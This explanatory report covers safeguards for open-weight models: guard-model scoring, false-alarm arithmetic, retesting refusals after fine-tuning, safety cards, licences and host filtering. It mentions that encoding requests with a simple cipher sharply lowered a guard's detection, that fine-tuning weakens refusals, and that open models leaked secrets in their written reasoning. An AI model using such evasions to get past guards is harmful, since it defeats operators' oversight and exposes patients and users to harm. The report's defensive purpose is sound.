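In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* listed 11 ways to reduce the risks of open weights. It described training data filtering and audits in which testers can alter the weights as among the most important. Both normally happen before release, so the dental software company takes no part in either.

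The safeguards the company can add for itself are mostly filters and monitoring tools around the model. Anyone with the weights can switch these off, but the institute considers them useful against accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated users, and as components that downstream developers can build into products.

### How a guard model works

Mistral released a guard model called Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, and according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) it runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The operator sends it a yes/no question, the text or image to check, and an instruction that sets the context and strictness. The question serves as the policy, so the dental software company could ask "Does this answer recommend a dose of a sedative?" and change the question the next day without retraining the model.

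The guard produces one score for "yes" and one for "no", z_yes and z_no, and software turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, s is about 0.88. The operator flags or blocks everything that scores above a threshold. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.5 in its tests, but operators can choose a different one.

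The model's training set has about 54 million examples. For some of these, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. A test of unfamiliar policies was built in a similar way. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get a "no" when the question is about physical violence.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, also accepts a policy written by the operator, but it is slower because it reasons before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4 have fixed lists of harm categories, so neither would flag a sedative dose unless it fell under one of those categories.

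Even a flexible guard can only classify the text it is given. Shieldstral might reliably detect that an answer gives a fasting time before sedation, but the company can't rely on it to check whether the time is correct. The company could send every such answer to a dentist, or replace it with advice to phone the practice. A guard also can't determine whether an answer reveals someone else's appointment unless the text includes who is asking. An access rule in the booking software would handle that better.

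### Independent measurements

In Mistral's own tests, Shieldstral had an average F1 score of 84.9% on text, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard. F1 combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) with recall R (the share of harmful items caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most useful outside comparison, came out in the same month but doesn't include Shieldstral. It tested 18 guard models on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, 57% of them harmful. It also collected answers and written reasoning from four small open models, two of which had their refusals removed. Three larger AI models labelled everything by majority vote, and people stepped in where the models could not point to supporting text.

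| Guard model | Parameters | F1 on requests | F1 on answers | F1 on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5% | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 billion | 60.5% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

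Most guards did worst on written reasoning, where Ubicloud's testers had found open models leaking secrets. All of them may do worse in practice than in the table, because the harmless requests came from real conversations and the harmful ones from a safety test, so a guard could partly separate them by style. Attackers can also weaken a guard by disguising requests. YuFeng-XGuard's score on answers fell to 35.2% when they encoded a request with a simple cipher.

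Public benchmark scores are a poor basis for choosing a guard model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones.

False-alarm rates vary even more than F1 scores. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) puts them below 1% for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on ordinary harmless data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Both papers promote methods that compete with these guards, which makes the low figures more believable.

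The results reverse on harmless requests that sound alarming. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on the thousand hardest requests of this kind from a public benchmark. Qwen3Guard flagged 73% to 82% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%, while the paper's own guards flagged 7% and 15%. Although these figures come from a rival, the dental software company should expect more false alarms than a company that sells train tickets, because patients write about needles, blood, painkillers and being knocked out.

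### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a hosting provider handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 90 harmful requests, misses 10, and flags 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its 2,088 flags are correct.

If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter detects and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

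share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When harmful requests are this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false alarm rate, f, than on the detection rate, d. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 4.8%, while cutting f to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

This also explains why a good F1 score can mislead. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard had the best balance on requests, missing 9.58% of harmful ones and flagging 9.11% of harmless ones. About 93% of its flags were correct, because more than half of the requests in those tests were harmful. With the same error rates at the hosting provider, it would flag about 9,100 harmless requests a day, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Llama Guard 4, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag only about 100 a day, but it misses many more harmful requests.

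Someone has to decide how to handle the flagged requests. If the provider blocks them all, it wrongly refuses nearly 2,000 people a day. If staff spend three minutes reading each one, reviewing a day's requests takes 104 hours, or 13 people working eight-hour days.

A higher threshold reduces the review work but also catches fewer harmful requests. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 80%, the hosting provider would have about 580 flags to review, 14% of them correct, and would miss ten more harmful requests. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. Missing ten requests for a phishing email is less serious than missing ten messages from patients describing an overdose.

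Operators can also reduce the harm each false alarm does. The dental software company could block only the highest scores and answer the middle range with a standard message asking the patient to phone the practice, which does little damage when the flag is wrong. Larger companies add a second check. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, Uber monitors more than 200,000 AI agent sessions a day with a fast detector and investigates further only the threats flagged with the highest confidence.

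The company needs labelled examples from its own product to set any threshold. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 50,000 requests to find 50 harmful ones. Writing harmful examples is quicker, but they may not resemble what patients send.

### Running and updating the guard

Shieldstral is free to download, but developers may have to run it themselves. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that the company offers no hosted version, and the model's Hugging Face page listed no hosting provider just after release. Running it adds little computation for a company with a large main model, since a guard with 3 billion parameters does about 3% as many calculations per token as a model that uses 100 billion. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* advises asking one policy question at a time, so each extra question adds roughly another 3%. A single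 broad question about a list of harms takes less computation but gives staff less information about why something was flagged.

Other guards' explanations don't yet fill that gap. Wu and colleagues tested whether three guards that explain their verdicts could identify the harmful passage. The best scored under 15% for overlap with the correct text, so an employee would still have to read the whole conversation.

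Guards also go out of date. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the upkeep of a guard sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company where several of them work. Staff needed 40 to 90 hours to adapt the guard to each new kind of attack or harmful content, and could make three or four of these updates a month. This takes 120 to 360 hours a month, roughly one or two full-time jobs.

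Sangfor then automated most of the process, and human effort fell to about two hours per threat. The automated system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over, but it depended on a security team to confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples. A thirty-person company could not justify such a team for one assistant. The maker of a guard could spread the team's cost over thousands of users, if they install its updates.

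### Retesting after fine-tuning

A guard may stop some harmful answers from a model whose refusals have weakened, but the company still needs to know that they have weakened. The size of the test matters. If a model gives harmful answers to a share c of harmful requests, n requests will reveal at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − c)^n

A company needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one if c is 5%, and 299 if c is 1%. It also has to run the same requests on the original model for comparison.

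Reading 299 answers by hand is tedious, so developers can use a guard model to sort them first. Shieldstral can classify whether an answer is a refusal, with F1 scores of 90% to 95% in Mistral's own tests. If the fine-tuned model refuses nearly everything in the test, staff can read the few answers not classified as refusals and check a sample of the rest.

Free software can also do some of the engineering. NVIDIA's Garak tests whether a model leaks data, can be jailbroken or follows hidden instructions in its input, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on a model. Two other Microsoft tools fit the dental software company's problem more closely. RAMPART turns past incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes, so if a patient reported a sedation mistake in March, the company would test for it before every later release. Assert turns requirements written in ordinary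 language into tests.

These tools supply only part of the skill that the company lacks. Someone must still know that errors about fasting times are dangerous and write the correct answers. Tool makers have released the software, but its release does not show how many small companies use it or whether they catch more faults. Similarly, publishing advice does not show that developers follow it. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with an instruction to recheck at least the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, but they report no trial of whether developers would comply.

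### Adding safety examples to the training data

Downstream developers can also try to prevent the loss by mixing refusals into their fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo still showed more than half of the increase in harmful answers seen without them. It did slightly worse with 1,000 safety examples than with 500, but with only 330 test requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

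The Alpaca collection has about 50,000 examples, so 500 made up only 1% of the mixture. A larger share, or examples closer to the product, might give more protection. The dental software company could write requests for painkiller doses and sedation advice, each with an answer that refers the patient to a dentist. It should also include similar but harmless requests, such as a patient asking when the sedation appointment starts. Otherwise the assistant may learn to refuse anyone who mentions sedation. Writing good examples takes a dentist's time, which costs more than the extra training.

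A company without an engineer could buy managed fine-tuning, where a provider trains the model. The provider could add tested safety examples to every customer's training data and give the customer a comparison of the model's refusals before and after training. Managed fine-tuning can still weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. A buyer should therefore ask for the before-and-after figures.

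### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a model card with fixed fields for much of the information missing from today's cards. The upstream developer would fill in the card at release, and anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace it. Developers would report which other models' answers went into the training data and whether people or an AI model graded answers during safety training. They would also report how the model behaved under role play and gradual escalation, how many requests testers sent, and how much effort it took to get past the safeguards. One part of the card covers medical content, including whether the model avoids giving treatment instructions.

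The dental software company most needs to know the model's refusal rates before and after harmless fine-tuning. The card has a free-text field for the first rate, but formal benchmark results are optional. For the second, it has only a field for how little extra training is enough to weaken the safeguards, "if known". A developer could therefore complete the card honestly without giving the company either rate.

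Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost money without informing anyone. They reply that the readers in this case are technically capable. But owners have left thousands of model servers open to the internet, which is evidence against that reply, at least for small operators. These operators might need a one-page summary more than a long form.

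Self-reporting is another weakness, since developers can choose flattering tests. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, checks by repositories, and badges for well-documented models, but leave it to later research to determine whether these measures reduce misuse. Upstream developers would pay for most of them.

### Use policies and tailored licences

Use policies differ from model to model. DeepSeek's terms restrict military uses, for instance, while the licence for the image model Stable Diffusion restricts medical uses. With a standard template, a small company would not have to compare several documents before combining models.

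Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache 2.0 licence to give such policies legal force. Their version refers to models and outputs instead of source code, and states whether people may train other models on the outputs. It attaches the use policy to the licence, which removes the conflict between a permissive licence and a separate list of prohibitions. It also covers rights other than copyright, because courts may decide that weights have no human author and so no copyright to license.

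The main objection is that the rewritten licence would not be open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, and a ban on surveillance or medical decisions discriminates in this way. Developers who value the open-source label might refuse the licence, and a company's lawyers might prefer terms they already know. Broad bans can also block good uses. A rule against medical advice, meant to stop fraudsters, could prevent a careful dental company from explaining how to clean a retainer.

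Chae and colleagues argue that explicit rules would give researchers more certainty, and that norms can influence behaviour even where nobody sues. That influence is plausible for companies with a reputation to protect, but less so for criminals. Partnership on AI also warns that such licences are hard to enforce. It suggests asking users to accept the terms before they download a model, so that they at least have a chance to read them.

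### Filtering and monitoring by hosts

A host that screens traffic by default would relieve its customers of several jobs. Participants in a 2024 Partnership on AI workshop said that hosts that run models can monitor use much as application developers can, and their recommendations included clear moderation rules for hosted models. These were opinions, not results. The limited testing so far is discouraging, since the services that Ubicloud's testers used, including Moonshot's own, blocked almost nothing.

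Hosts have a weak incentive to strengthen their safeguards. Several hosts often sell the same model at the same price, so one that pays for filters and turns some customers away may lose business to one that does neither. Few laws outside China require hosts to filter for business customers. The UK AI Security Institute also lists customer identity checks. These would make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but only at hosts that use them.

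Host-based controls would raise prices for customers and reduce their privacy. The host's software has to process messages to filter them, and its staff may have to read some to investigate abuse, which the dental software company wanted to avoid. A host could run the guard in memory and keep only a count of flags, but it could not then search earlier messages when a new kind of fraud came to light.

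The company would also lose some independence. If the host tightened its filter overnight and began to block questions about sedation, the company could not restore the old version. Hugging Face's engineers had a similar problem with closed providers' filters during their breach. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring notice of changes and letting the company set thresholds for its own product, within limits.

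As a compromise, self-hosting software could install a guard model with each model and turn it on by default, while letting the owner opt out. Conversations would stay on the owner's machine. The smallest guards need little memory. At four bits per parameter, Shieldstral takes up about 2 GB, so it might just fit beside a compressed 14-billion-parameter model on a 10 GB graphics card. The owner would still have to handle whatever the guard flags.

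### Tracing models and reporting incidents

Two techniques help a developer find out what a model is. The first, a digital signature, proves that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. If someone alters a single weight, the check fails. This protects the dental software company against a tampered download of Ergo, but it doesn't help identify a derivative, which differs from the original by design.

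A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that is meant to survive fine-tuning. A company could use it to check whether a supplier built on the promised model, and a repository could use it to find derivatives that need a fix. The UK AI Security Institute compares model tracing to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort. The Institute sees getting distribution platforms to adopt the methods as the main obstacle.

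Incident reporting also depends on shared institutions, because others can learn from a supplier's mistake only if they hear about it. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, asked for comments on draft guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the draft, an organisation would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, tell those affected, look for controls that fail repeatedly and publish advice. That would address a complaint raised at NIST's workshops, that nobody knows where to report a model's misbehaviour. But the draft covers security incidents involving AI agents, so a wrong fasting time might not qualify unless an attacker had caused it.

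### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and its partners launched in July 2026 to build and share open security tools, produced the SAFE draft. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) announced the Linux Foundation's support for the alliance on 27 July. By 4 August, the alliance had more than 120 members.

By then many software tools were available, including Shieldstral, testing tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft, and programs that restrict what an agent can see and do. NVIDIA was also publishing signed sets of instructions for agents, each with a card describing what it does. For the dental software company, limiting an agent's permissions may help more than adding another guard model, because an assistant that has no technical means of opening another patient's record can't disclose it, even if fine-tuning has badly damaged its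 refusals.

Most of these tools came from members' own projects, and some members would probably have published theirs without an alliance. NVIDIA's account lists what members released and a few of their own performance figures, but it doesn't include how many small developers had adopted the tools or had fewer incidents as a result. The alliance focuses on cybersecurity and largely leaves problems such as bad medical advice and unfair loan decisions to others.

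The alliance also has a political aim. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* asks governments to avoid blanket restrictions on open frontier models and to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools. Many members sell chips, hosting or models that would benefit, though free tools are useful whatever the motive. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make several of the strongest open-weight models, were not among the founding partners and so had not committed to supplying anything.

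### Matching remedies to shortages

| Remedy | Shortage it eases | Who mainly pays | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard models | Skill | Operator, for computing and review | Independent accuracy scores for several guards |
| Shared testing tools | Skill | Tool makers, then operators' staff time | Free software |
| Safety examples in training data | Skill | Operator | Prevented less than half of the loss in one experiment |
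| Safety card | Information | Upstream developer and anyone who fine-tunes | A template |
| Standard policies and licences | Information, some incentive | Upstream developer | Draft licence terms |
| Host filters and monitoring | Skill, computing power | Customers, through prices and lost privacy | Little protection where testers checked |
| Signatures and fingerprints | Information | Developers and repositories | Signed files, tracing that people can evade |
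| SAFE incident sharing | Information | Organisations that take part | A draft for comment |
| Research grants | Money, computing power | Taxpayers and donors | Audits and tests that anyone can use |

Grants have paid for some of the evidence in the table. Korean public money funded the audit of 500 model cards, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and a gift from Google funded the guard tests by Wu and colleagues. Small companies can use the audit and the tests for free. But a grant usually ends when the paper appears, and a public test loses value as developers train on it, so someone would have to pay for new questions every year.

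No remedy in the table pays for someone to read flags every day, and few give a company a reason to start. Customers could give companies a reason by buying safety work together. For example, a dental association could pay a dentist and an engineer $100 an hour, for 100 hours each a year, to write and run a private test of booking assistants. The test would cost $20,000 a year, or $500 for each of 40 suppliers. Each supplier would get questions it could not have written alone, and dental practices could refuse to buy from any supplier that had not passed since its last fine-tune.
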